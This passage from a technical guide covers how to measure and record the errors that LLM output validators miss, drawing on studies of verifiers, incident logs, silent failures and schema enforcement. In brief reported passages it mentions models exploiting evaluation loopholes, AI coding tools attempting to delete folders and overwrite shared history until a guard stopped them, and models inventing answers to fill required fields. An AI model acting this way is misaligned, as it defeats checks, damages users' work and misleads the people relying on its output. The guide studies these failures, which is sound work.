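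Experiments with known numbers of errors confirm this tendency to underestimate. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for 38 spelling and grammar mistakes planted in a text, and the plain method underestimated the total. They then grouped the mistakes by how many readers had found them and estimated each group separately. One way of grouping still underestimated the total, and another overestimated it.

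Briand and colleagues used more realistic material, from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight professionals had read each of eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from these readers, estimated the number of defects from each team's findings, and compared the estimate with the known number. Overall the estimates were too low, and none of the methods was accurate enough for teams of fewer than four.

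They recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for defects that differ in difficulty. For two reviewers, its simplest version takes the number of different errors they found together and adds half the number that only one of them found. The shop's reviewers found 36 errors, 18 of which only one reviewer found, so the estimate becomes 36 + 9, or 45. In the example with 60 real errors, the jackknife gives 48, which is closer than the earlier estimate of 43 but still well short of 60.

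The shop is unlikely to pay four people to read the same refunds. With two, it should treat 40 as probably too low. Comparing the two reviewers' lists still shows that they overlook errors. The errors on only one list are worth discussing, because some will turn out to be disagreements about what the shop requires.

### A review of both verdicts

Reviews often cover only rejected outputs, as Verma's study of 1,126 did, because rejections are few and already logged. Rajan instead reviewed only patches that passed the tests, 1,344 in all. That review gives the share of accepted patches that were wrong, but not the share of wrong patches that the tests caught.

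Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) reviewed both accepted and rejected outputs in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They took true theorems and dropped one condition from each, which usually makes the statement false. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the number 2 is a counterexample. They trained a small language model to find counterexamples to thousands of such statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate program for each statement to check whether a proposed counterexample met the remaining conditions and broke the conclusion.

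The researchers abandoned a set of hand-written tests for these programs. Judging the code was slow and subjective because many of the programs use shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the cases that arise. Instead, they sampled 177 of the model's real outputs, and one researcher judged each output without relying on the program's verdict.

| The program's verdict | Reviewed | Reviewer agreed | Disagreed | 95% interval for disagreement |
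|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 101 | 99 | 2 (2.0%) | 0.5% to 6.9% |
| Rejected | 76 | 74 | 2 (2.6%) | 0.7% to 9.1% |

One of the two wrongly accepted outputs met the conditions but did not make the conclusion false, and the other described an impossible mathematical object. Zouak and colleagues write that they traced no case to an incorrect checking program, but they explain this only for the rejections. Accepting a proposed counterexample that leaves the conclusion true looks very much like a program error.

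The two wrong rejections had causes outside the program. In one, the instructions to the model showed the name `Matrix` where the program required `sympy.Matrix`. In the other, the statement was still true without the dropped condition, so the model correctly answered that there was no counterexample.

The count of 74 depends on what the reviewer counted as correct. Several of the confirmed rejections also had the right mathematics and only a wrong name in the code, sometimes the same `Matrix`. These would be false rejections if only the mathematics mattered. The researchers cannot say how many there were, because only nine of the 76 rejections have written comments. They also acknowledge that they cannot measure agreement between reviewers, because there was only one, who was an author.

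They summarise the review as 97.7% accuracy, which is 173 of 177. That figure depends on how many accepted and rejected outputs they chose to sample, and it is not the coverage. Coverage also depends on how often the program accepts. The best-trained models got about half of their outputs accepted on the test statements. At that proportion, the two disagreement rates in the table imply that the programs accept about 2% of wrong outputs. If a validator with the same two rates accepted 92% of outputs, as the shop's does, its miss rate would be 19%:

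0.92 × 0.020 / (0.92 × 0.020 + 0.08 × 0.974) = 0.19

Far fewer outputs would be wrong in total, and a larger share of the wrong ones would be among those accepted. A review of both accepted and rejected outputs therefore needs to report how many there were of each, along with the two error rates.

### Official guidance on sampling

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking any automated scoring against human judgements "on a representative sample" and reporting results with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. Ten governments' AI measurement bodies and similar institutions have agreed on this basic requirement. The advice is for outside evaluators who test models, but it applies equally to validators. The document builds on a draft by the US standards agency NIST, *Towards Best Practices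 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026.

The Network suggests reading transcripts to find faults in a test, particularly those of failed runs and anomalous outputs. An evaluator who read only those transcripts would be reviewing rejected outputs. The same document warns that models can exploit loopholes to score highly without solving the task, and those runs are among the accepted ones.

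IMDA describes how to diagnose the errors that an output filter lets through. It advises starting human review with "targeted sampling" of grey areas, and suggests a full review if that reveals serious problems. Targeted sampling finds misses quickly, and the shop might start with records where the amount equals the order total. But the shop cannot estimate the miss rate this way, because nobody knows how the chosen records differ from the rest. A full review of 9,200 records would take about 300 hours, and the shop could answer most of its questions from a random sample in a fraction of that time.

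The Network also mentions prediction-powered inference, which combines a small human review with a language model's verdicts on a much larger set. Suppose a model judges all 9,200 accepted records and flags 150. In the random sample of 300, it flags five, while the human reviewer finds six wrong. The model has undercounted by one in 300, or about 31 in 9,200, so the corrected estimate is 181 misses.

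The gain depends on how often the model and the reviewer disagree. If four of the model's five flags are correct, it has made three mistakes in the sample (one false flag and two missed errors). The margin of error then shrinks from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.1, as if the reviewer had read nearly 600 records. If the model had instead flagged 15 records, five of them correctly, it would have made 11 mistakes, and the combined estimate would be less precise than the human review alone. When 2% of records are wrong, this simple form of the method helps only if the model judges nearly every record correctly.

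## Recording misses in deployed systems

Once the validator is in service, people discover some misses without sampling for them. For example, a customer might complain about a refund, or an accountant might find two payments for one order. The shop can't estimate its miss rate from these cases, because people notice some errors more easily than others. But each case is a real error that got past the deployed rules, so it is worth recording properly.

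Suppose the accountant finds the second €80 refund for the parcel that arrived late. The record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Began | 2 March |
| Noticed | 14 April, after 43 days |
| Noticed by | Accountant, while matching payments to orders |
| Requirement broken | The shop pays each refund once |
| Rule that should have caught it | None |
| Rule added | A person reviews any second refund on an order |
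| Does the new rule catch it? | Yes, tested on the original record |
| Other cases | 14 |
| Versions | Model, prompt and validator in use on 2 March |

The gap's start date is usually earlier than the case somebody noticed. Here the shop ran the new rule on all its stored records and found 14 other double refunds, the oldest from 2 March. The model and prompt versions are useful because a gap often starts when somebody changes one of them.

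Official incident reports use similar fields. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission separates the start date, end date and date of detection, but nobody has settled how precise the dates must be. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, so that investigators can later work out the cause. For the shop, this means keeping the email and the model's original text with the refund record.

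Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is a public example of such a record. It is about three faulty changes to a coding product in spring 2026 rather than a validator, but it gives most of the same information.

| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
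| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Users' complaints prompted the investigation, though at first Anthropic could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, which is the same test as running a new rule on the original wrong record. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

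Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that users began reporting in early August 2025, weeks before the company opened an investigation. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the problem and that privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. The shop may face the same conflict between protecting privacy and finding errors. If it deletes customers' emails after a month, nobody can later tell which of the older refunds were wrong.

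### Who notices

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services and 13.7% of those in other cloud services, and monitoring software found the rest. The difference may be partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Most of the serious incidents were slow responses or failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid model output, but users often reported those.

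There is less evidence on how often companies themselves look for wrong outputs. In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, a survey from July 2024, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees review everything it produces before use. A similar share said employees check a fifth of it or less. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) asked 31 practitioners how they evaluate the AI agents they have deployed. The methods included human review in 74% of cases, checks by a language model in 52%, and hand-written rules in 42%. LangChain sells evaluation tools, and its *State of Agent Engineering* reports 59.8% for human review and 53.3% for model judges. It also reports that 44.8% of organisations evaluate live traffic.

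None of these figures measures what share of accepted outputs people read. *Measuring Agents in Production* comes closest, with a practice that two teams described in interviews. A language model scores its confidence in each output, and experts read the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One of the teams, which helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatments, gets its other feedback late, through financial losses or delays for patients.

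*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly 38% of task failures in deployed agents to output that the next program could not parse, but it gives no data for that figure, and all its measured results come from benchmarks. Parsing failures are easy to notice because the next program stops. One benchmark result may help with diagnosis. A language model looked for the causes of 26 failed runs, once with only the failed run and once with a successful run of the same task for comparison. Its explanation was better with the successful run in 12 cases and worse in none.

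### Silent failures in a personal assistant

The fullest set of records comes from Wu, who runs a personal assistant that sends its owner digests and answers over WhatsApp and Discord. The assistant has been in service since March 2026 and consists of about 40 scheduled jobs that use models from eight providers. By June it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 declarative checks. Each check states a condition that the system must meet, and a program verifies these conditions every day.

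Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed but no automatic indicator showed a problem. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating system | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A standard command was missing on the live computer, so every tool that used it seemed unavailable |
| Wrong assumption in the code | 4 | A program read the model's output by line position, so one missing line shifted every later field |
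| Error suppressed or stripped of its cause | 5 | An exhausted free quota showed up only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Error turned into plausible content | 4 | A model wrote a news analysis based on error messages |
| Step forgotten, or diagnostic tool blocked | 8 | Nobody put a finished job on the schedule, so it never ran |

The line-position fault most resembles a miss by the refund validator. The user received messages whose title was a row of separator characters, and a rule requiring the title to be text would have accepted them.

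The news analysis shows how an error can turn into a convincing output. A malformed character cut a request short, and it failed. A logging function then wrote the error messages where the news items for the next step should have been. The model had been told to find trends in the news, so it described a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The system sent this to the owner as a routine digest, in which every field could have been valid.

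A person reading the output found roughly 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Wu has since set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would.

This share probably doesn't apply to the shop. The assistant's owner receives every output and has a reason to read it, and Wu describes the operator as unusually attentive, while nobody at the shop normally looks at an accepted refund. At two minutes a record, someone could check 15 accepted refunds in half an hour each week. If 2% of accepted records are wrong, the chance that those 15 include at least one miss is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%.

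#### The audit of 15 incidents

Wu then reviewed the first 15 incidents to determine whether the checks already in place could have caught them and whether the checks added afterwards would stop them from recurring.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Earlier checks would have caught it fully | 0 of 15 |
| Earlier checks would have given partial warning | 2 of 15 |
| Missed because no check had considered that category | 12 of 15 |
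| New checks would block at least half of such failures | 13 of 15 |

The existing checks fully caught none of the incidents, but this is almost true by definition, because an incident entered the collection only if the indicators had stayed green. The same goes for the unit tests, which discovered close to none of the failures. The 12 incidents in categories that no check covered are more informative, because the selection rule did not determine why the checks missed an incident. Writing the existing checks more carefully would not have caught these 12.

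The figure of 13 is partly a judgement about the future. It has some support from an exercise in which Wu deliberately caused 16 failures, ten of them repeats of known incidents. The checks missed some of the failures at first, and caught all 16 only after Wu added checks for those.

Fixes seem to have worked better when they covered more of the code. One missing line was added in a single place, but two days later the same line was found to be missing in eight others. No failure recurred after Wu set up an automatic scan for it across all the code, though eight weeks is a short time to watch for a recurrence.

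All of this evidence comes from one system. Its owner and an AI assistant sorted the incidents by cause, and no outsider repeated the sorting. The collection also leaves out failures that nobody had found by the end of the study. The system was only about three months old, so no recorded failure could have gone unnoticed for much longer than that, and the true durations are probably longer than the recorded ones. The shop's records will have the same bias, particularly in the first few months.

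### The 67 empty checks

Some of the assistant's 827 checks had never checked anything. Each check was an entry in a configuration file, and a program read the code from one field of the entry and ran it. In 67 entries, the code was in a field with a different name. In simplified form, with invented names, this is what happened:

```
check = {"name": "backup is recent", "script": "assert backup_age < 24"}
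exec(check.get("code", ""))
```

The second line looks for a field called `code`, finds none, and runs an empty string instead. Empty code raises no error, so the check passed every day for months. The daily summary also missed checks that crashed, because it counted only results marked "fail". When a check was marked "error", the summary still reported that all conditions held.

Wu found the 67 by deliberately breaking the system. After adding a check, Wu creates the problem it should detect, confirms that the check raises an alarm, and then undoes the damage. One new check raised no alarm, and investigating it led Wu to the others. This practice also exposed checks that searched the code for a certain phrase and found it in their own text.

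The tester introduces a fault into whatever the rule checks and leaves the rule itself unchanged, unlike in mutation testing. This also reveals a rule that never runs. In a copy of the whole system, the shop could submit a refund request for an order that has already been refunded and confirm that the new rule holds the request for review.

### Automating the reader

If a person reading the output finds most of the failures, a program might be able to do some of the reading. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, built one for outputs in which a model had turned an error into plausible content. Five hand-written rules scan the assistant's texts each day. For example, one checks for error codes in a digest, and another checks for headings with nothing beneath them. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text and must quote its evidence word for word. A program discards any quotation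 that doesn't appear in the text and drops the reported failure if no quotations remain.

By then there were 24 labelled incidents. The observer could fully detect only three of them and partly detect five. The other 16, such as a job that never ran, left nothing in the output for it to read.

Wu first tested the five rules without the language model:

- They caught all six known cases. This follows from the design, since Wu had written the rules from past incidents, but disabling any one of the relevant rules did let its case through.
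- They flagged none of four correct texts. Four is too few to establish much. Rules that wrongly flagged half of all correct texts would still pass four in a row 6% of the time.
- They caught none of four new kinds of fabrication, such as a made-up conference acceptance. Wu had chosen cases that no rule was designed for.

#### The live trial

The builder of a detector has an interest in declaring it ready, so Wu preregistered the trial, setting the criteria before seeing the results. A run just before the trial period had wrongly flagged repeated star ratings, and Wu had repaired that rule. The observer then ran for 26 days without affecting anything and raised no alarms. This met the criteria, so Wu switched on the alerts. Wu set the rules for analysing the live period on 31 July, a few days after it began but before reading its data.

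The observer raised no alarms on the 12 live days with usable data either. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is therefore 0 / 0, which Wu reports as undefined. The language model runs only after a rule fires, so the live period did not test it.

Another 56 daily runs up to October also triggered no alarm. During that time, the owner noticed that a nightly summary had invented a credibility label for one source and upgraded another. The five rules could not detect either error. Wu added a sixth rule the same day.

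#### The observer's own failures

The observer had ten silent failures of its own during development. Among them were these:

- For five days it scanned three disabled jobs because it looked for the list of jobs in the wrong place. Its log recorded a success each day.
- It read only the first 2,000 characters of a text and reported that the text was cut off.
- Its tests added about three invented failures a day to the real history for around two months.
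- The setting that should have switched on the alerts was not connected to the program.
- Once Wu had connected it, the program added its findings too late to affect the quality scores, while the report stated that they did.

None of the ten failures showed up in its ordinary operation. People found them by reading its reports critically, auditing the code, or testing the switch before relying on it. Wu's draft list had only eight, and comparing it with the change log added the other two. The shop could likewise check its own records against refund corrections in the accounts.

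Later audits found more checks that had failed but appeared to succeed. One alert searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, but its unit test passed because the test supplied the phrase itself. For about five months, two jobs saved notes that contained only a fragment of a command, and the software reported "recorded" each time. The jobs had saved 327 such notes by the time the owner noticed that a count was zero.

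A check can also reject correct output. One quality check calculated the share of items the model had rated, but the output format had changed four months earlier, so the share was meaningless. The check discarded a correct report, and the owner got only an alert. A log of misses should therefore include false rejections, which outdated rules can cause.

A nightly summary had been drawing nearly all its sources from a single month because it always sampled the same end of the archive. A repair made it sample the other end. The repair passed all 22 of its tests but did not solve the problem, because the tests checked only the sampling mechanism and not which months appeared in the summary.

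### What happens after a fix

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) followed fixes over six weeks in a personal collection of documents and scripts that three AI coding tools edited every day under shared rules. It lists 118 failures and what the owner did about each.

| Fix | Failures |
|---|---|
| Correct the affected document, with no new rule | 57 |
| Add or change code, such as a check before each saved change | 38 |
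| Add or change a written instruction | 23 |

Of the 118 failures, 39 were followed by another of the same kind, eight were not, and 71 have unknown outcomes, mostly because less than a week had passed since the fix. Among the 47 failures with known outcomes, 83% recurred, but that overstates the problem because a recurrence counted as soon as it happened, while "did not recur" required seven days without one. The share of all 118 that recurred could be anywhere from 33% to 93%. The shop's record should therefore include a date to check for recurrences, or most of its entries will end up as unknown too.

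Outdated documentation accounted for 48 of the failures, though 35 of these came from audits on a single day. Each new check stopped one form of it, such as a wrong file count, but a different form appeared within nine days. The shop will probably have a similar problem if it writes each rule too narrowly around the case that prompted it. For example, a rule against refunding the same order twice will not stop a second refund that the model assigns to another of the customer's orders.

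The fixes caused failures as well. A guard against dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit that quoted one, and did so again weeks later. It also let the real command through if another option came before it. The owner had a program synchronise the files every few minutes so that the tools would not edit old copies, but this sometimes created conflicts while a tool was working. Still, the guard stopped 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the shared history.

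In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited the documents for 47 statements known to be outdated and 20 errors that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had planted. On average, it found 80% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones. The shop should expect a similar gap if it uses planted errors to measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches. The 47 outdated statements may even have been relatively easy to find, because an earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of them.

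#### Whether an old rule is still needed

A rule written for one model may be unnecessary for the next. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this by recreating five past failures, each with and without its fix, and running Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on each version. The model declined one of the tasks. Of the other four failures, only the wrong file counts recurred, in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it. The other three failures did not occur in any run.

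Three runs are too few to show that a failure will not recur. Two of the three tests also did not show whether the fix still mattered, because the model did not attempt the forbidden action or because another instruction against it was still in place. But the exercise took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so repeating it for each new model would be cheap.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends noting which model prompted each rule and retiring rules that no longer change anything. Retiring rules makes sense for written instructions, which take up space in the model's input. The shop has less reason to delete a rule from its validator, because a lookup takes very little compute and the supplier's next update may bring the old error back. It should delete a rule mainly when the rule starts rejecting correct refunds.

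## Separating specification errors from coding errors

A validator can let through a wrong refund because nobody wrote the rule against it or because the code doesn't apply the rule correctly. A clearer policy helps only with the first problem and more tests only with the second, so the shop should record which one caused each miss.

### Sorting a miss

A reviewer should first confirm that the record is wrong, since the standard used to judge it can be at fault, as with the benchmark answer keys that contradicted their own tasks. The reviewer can then find the cause by asking four questions in order and stopping at the first "no", which identifies it.

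1. Did anybody write the requirement down for the validator to enforce? A line in the model's instructions doesn't count.
2. Did they write it correctly? To find out, a person applies the written sentence to the record by hand. If the record satisfies the sentence, the sentence is wrong.
3. Does the code enforce the sentence? The shop can run the rule by itself on the stored record, with the order data as they stood at the time. If the rule accepts the record, the code is wrong.
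4. Did the rule run, and did its verdict count? If the rule rejects the record when run by itself, the live system must have skipped it, given it different data or ignored its verdict.

A "no" to question 1 or 2 means a specification error, and a "no" to question 3 or 4 means a coding error. The four misses below are from the refund validator, and two of them happened after the validator was changed.

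| Miss | First "no" | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| €80 refunded, although the agent promised €20 | 1: no rule mentions the promise | Have agents enter promises in the order database and look them up |
| 20 US dollars refunded on an order in euros | 2: the rule says only that the currency must be on the list | Require the order's own currency |
| €120 refunded on an €80 order, after a colleague renamed the `total` column | 3: the code accepts any amount if it can't find the total | Send the record to a person when the lookup fails |
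| A second refund paid, although the shop had added a rule to hold these for review | 4: the program calls the new rule only on first attempts, and this record was a retry | Call the rule on every attempt |

Whether a miss is a specification error or a coding error can depend on the date. Before the shop added its rule on second refunds, the last miss would have been a specification error.

The border between questions 1 and 2 is blurry, since someone could argue that the shop omitted the currency requirement rather than wrote it badly. This makes little difference because the repair is the same. A more important disagreement is whether a requirement nobody thought of counts as a specification error. If the shop records the answers to the questions as well as the label, it can count errors under either definition.

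### The claim that failures only move

Once the shop has sorted a few dozen misses, it may find that most are specification errors. The same pattern appeared with the argument graphs and the web services, where the rules worked and the misses came from constraints that existed only in prose. This invites the claim that a validator doesn't remove failures and only moves them into the specification. The claim has at least three versions:

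- As a team fixes coding errors, specification errors make up more of what remains.
- Enforcing a form makes the model put invented content into valid fields.
- A model that somebody optimises against the rules learns their gaps.

Each version needs evidence about the total number of wrong outputs before and after a change. The mix of errors afterwards is not enough.

### A growing share of what remains

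Suppose 120 of the shop's 184 misses are specification errors and 64 are coding errors, so specification errors make up 65% of the misses. If the shop repairs all its code, that share rises to 100%, but the number of specification errors stays at 120 and the shop pays 64 fewer wrong refunds. Errors would have shifted from the code to the specification only if the same emails now produced more than 120 specification errors.

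Specification errors can also make up 100% of the misses from the start. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested a schema for decision records by planting 164 errors. The schema check rejected all 51 records that lacked a required field and none of the other 113, which had emptied fields, missing extensions or broken links between fields. It even accepted a record with every field as empty as the schema allowed. The code did what the schema stated, but the schema had never covered these errors, so all 113 misses were specification errors. The paper notes that this result follows from the schema's definition and doesn't estimate how often such checks catch real defects.

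#### Bugs in verified systems

Mathematically verified software is a good test of this version of the claim, because a proof should remove nearly all coding errors in the part it covers. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. They read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

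| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required a server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build program overlooked the message that the prover had crashed, and reported success |
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
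| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The missing requirement about repeated requests closely resembles the shop's double refund. The server did filter out repeats, but when the researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness didn't include this property, which is another example of the disagreement about unstated requirements.

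Only two of the 16 bugs were in the specification, fewer than we would expect if verification moved failures there. Neither had yet caused a wrong result, but both would have let a faulty program pass. Most of the bugs came from assumptions that did not match the program's environment, such as the assumption that one read from the network returns a whole request. Counting all such assumptions as part of the specification would raise the total from two to 13, so the conclusion depends heavily on how "specification" is defined.

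The proofs also seem to have eliminated some failures. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs during a study of more than eight months and found none. In four comparable systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 555 bugs within a year, 12 of them protocol bugs. The comparison is imperfect because most of the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users, and nobody has counted the bugs in one system with and without its proof.

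#### Self-checks written from one specification

In an older experiment, *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) held the specification fixed. They asked 24 programmers to write checks for an aerospace application. The programmers first worked from the requirements specification alone, then added checks to an existing program with known faults.

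The programmers differed greatly in how effective their checks were. They all had the same specification, so it can't be the reason some programmers' checks missed faults that others caught. Some checks that could have caught a fault failed because they were in the wrong place in the program, and many checks reported errors that didn't exist. Checks based on the specification were generally less effective alone than when combined with checks based on the code. The checks also found faults that comparing 28 versions of the program on a million random inputs had not revealed.

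### Invented content in valid fields

The second version of the claim is that the model may make something up if a form has no space for "I don't know", which turns a visible failure into one the validator misses.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this with questions that have no answer. For example, a model is asked what people think, given a social media post with 12,400 likes and hundreds of replies but not the text of any reply. Thirteen models answered in three formats: in prose, in a schema where every field could be empty or contain "insufficient evidence", and in a schema with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often six of them invented an answer.

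| Model | Prose | Schema with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (usually refused) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (always refused) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is a clear case of a moved failure. When it answered in prose, it almost always admitted that it had no data, but when it had to fill in required fields, it invented opinions in all 40 trials. Most of the other models fit the claim less well. Nine of the thirteen already invented an answer at least 82% of the time in prose, so required fields could hardly make them worse. Haiku invented less with required fields because it refused to fill in the form. A program that expects JSON would treat that refusal as an error, which is inconvenient but visible.

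(A language model judged the prose answers and a program scored the JSON, so small differences between the columns mean little.)

The type of field also mattered. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about support calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a list. It never invented the required quotation from the customer, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. Invented values are therefore a greater risk in the shop's currency and reason fields, which accept only listed values, than in its free-text fields.

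Adding an "insufficient evidence" option to a schema doesn't stop every model from inventing answers. Usman ran five open models with software that enforced the schema and left this option available. In about 200 trials, no model used it in any field where doing so would have prevented an invented answer. Telling models not to guess helped when they answered in prose, but had no effect on four of six models when the fields were required.

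#### Lists with a minimum length

Real documents usually contain some of the requested information. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave models 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job advertisements, and asked them to list items such as the requests in an email. In some runs, the schema required more items than the document contained. One email contained a single request but the schema required three, so the model also listed a sentence of explanation and "Thanks, Alan".

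Across eight open models, the share of overlong lists rose from 34.5% to 55.4% when the software displayed a minimum number of items but didn't enforce it. Many lists were therefore too long even without the minimum. Among lists that were exactly right without a minimum, 35.2% gained false items when one was displayed, which is the clearest evidence of new errors. The minimum added no errors on documents with enough real items to meet it.

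Most of the false items were real text from the document, so about half of them passed a check that each item occurs in the source. Other remedies also had drawbacks:

- Adding a line to say that fewer items are fine removed the effect on average, but the models then left out more real items.
- When the software enforced the minimum, 90.1% of lists had false items. Allowing "N/A" as an item reduced this to 51.0%.
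- Asking again with the validator's error message raised the share from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B.

The sorting procedure puts these errors under question 2, because the minimum was wrong for those documents. A validator with this rule rejects the correct list and accepts the padded one, and each retry makes padding more likely. Barali and Paudel found such a rule, a minimum of two or more on lists of text or records, in only 0.3% of 9,542 real schemas.

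### Values with and without an enforced schema

Most of the shop's emails contain the right amount. In such cases, the effect of enforcing the format on accuracy varies a lot between models. Several studies have compared the same model on the same task, once with the format only in the prompt and once with software that enforces it. Besides the studies already mentioned, *Lot Machine* (2026) made this comparison for extracting entries from auction catalogues, and *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) made it for writing records such as orders and invoices.

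| Source | Model and task | Prompt only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* | Llama 3.2 1B, 14 small tasks | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Same study | Qwen3 0.6B, 14 small tasks | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| *Lot Machine* | InternVL3.5, auction catalogues | 71% | 69% |
| *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* | Weak model, records | 0% | 75% |
| Same study | Hermes 4 405B, records | 92.5% | 35.0% |
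| *ExtractBench* | GPT-5, loan agreements | 86.9% | 70.0% |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Qwen3 8B, maths problems | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Same study | Llama 3.1 8B, maths problems | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The studies measure accuracy differently, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. InternVL3.5 was an exception in its study, where most models improved slightly. *STAGE* (2026) reports that enforcing the schema on an untrained Qwen3 4B raised the share of outputs that fit it by three points but lowered the accuracy of the values by two.

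Without schema enforcement, Qwen3 0.6B failed two of 14 tasks. On a receipt, it wrote prices as text, which broke the schema. In another task, it called only one of the two tools it needed, which the schema allowed. Enforcement completely corrected the receipt, but the model still called only one tool in the other task.

Even with these scores, some errors go undetected. In the task with two tool calls, Llama 3.2 1B got full marks with enforcement because both calls and all their fields were present, but the body of the email it was supposed to send read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

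Other failures became easier to see with enforcement, because the vendors' services refused some schemas and nobody mistakes a refusal for a correct record. Largely because of these refusals, valid outputs in *ExtractBench* fell from 107 of 210 to 77. All the services rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs out of 42 without enforcement.

#### Why accuracy and misses can both rise

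Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement itself does no harm under two conditions. The schema must permit the correct answer, and the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer must stay the same. Enforcement removes forbidden tokens at each step and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If P(y) is the probability that the model would have written answer y without enforcement, the new probability is

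P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

where Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t of y. No Z can be above 1, so the correct answer can't become less likely.

The same formula applies to every wrong answer that the schema permits. Suppose a model writes 60% correct records, 10% that are wrong but valid and 30% that are invalid. In the simplest case, where the invalid records all branch off at one step, Z is 0.7 at that step. Correct records then rise to 60 / 70, or 86%. Misses, the wrong but valid records, rise from 10% to 10 / 70, or 14%. They are the only errors left, so total errors fall from 40% to 14%. Retrying until the validator accepts a record has the same effect.

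*PhantomFill* shows what happens when the first condition isn't met. If the honest answer is "no data" but the schema doesn't allow it, a model forced to follow the schema can only give wrong answers.

Nguyen and colleagues found that, other things being equal, enforcing both the format and simple limits on the answer beat free writing on word puzzles and mathematics. On a puzzle whose answer always had four letters, enforcing that length raised the accuracy of six models by 2.8 to 5.8 points. They attribute losses in earlier studies mostly to differences in the prompts. They scored correct answers in an unreadable format as wrong, so part of the gain comes from formatting.

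This is hard to reconcile with the 25-point loss for Llama 3.1 8B, which *Inference for Reasoning Models* attributes to enforcement after separating the effect of asking for JSON. The software and the exact model differed, and the disagreement remains unexplained. That paper recommends measuring accuracy with and without enforcement on the intended model, schema and software version. This seems right, given a table whose results range from a 75-point gain to a 57-point loss.

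### Telling a moved failure from an old one

Suppose the shop turns on an enforced schema, and a full inspection then finds 234 misses instead of 184. The extra 50 might be failures that have moved, but the totals don't show which records changed. To find out, the shop needs to run the model again on the same inputs and compare each new miss with the old output for that input.

| Old output for the same input | Misses now | Interpretation |
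|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the validator accepted it | 170 | Already there |
| Wrong, and the validator rejected it | 50 | Moved |
| Correct | 14 | New |

Suppose also that the schema prevented 400 of the 720 errors that the validator used to reject. Of those, 350 became correct records and 50 became misses, so the number of wrong records fell from 904 to 554. The validator still rejects the other 320. The miss rate rose from 20% to 42%, even though there are 39% fewer errors.

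Some records change by chance from one run to the next, which may explain all 14 new misses. Running the model twice with the old settings would show how much variation to expect.

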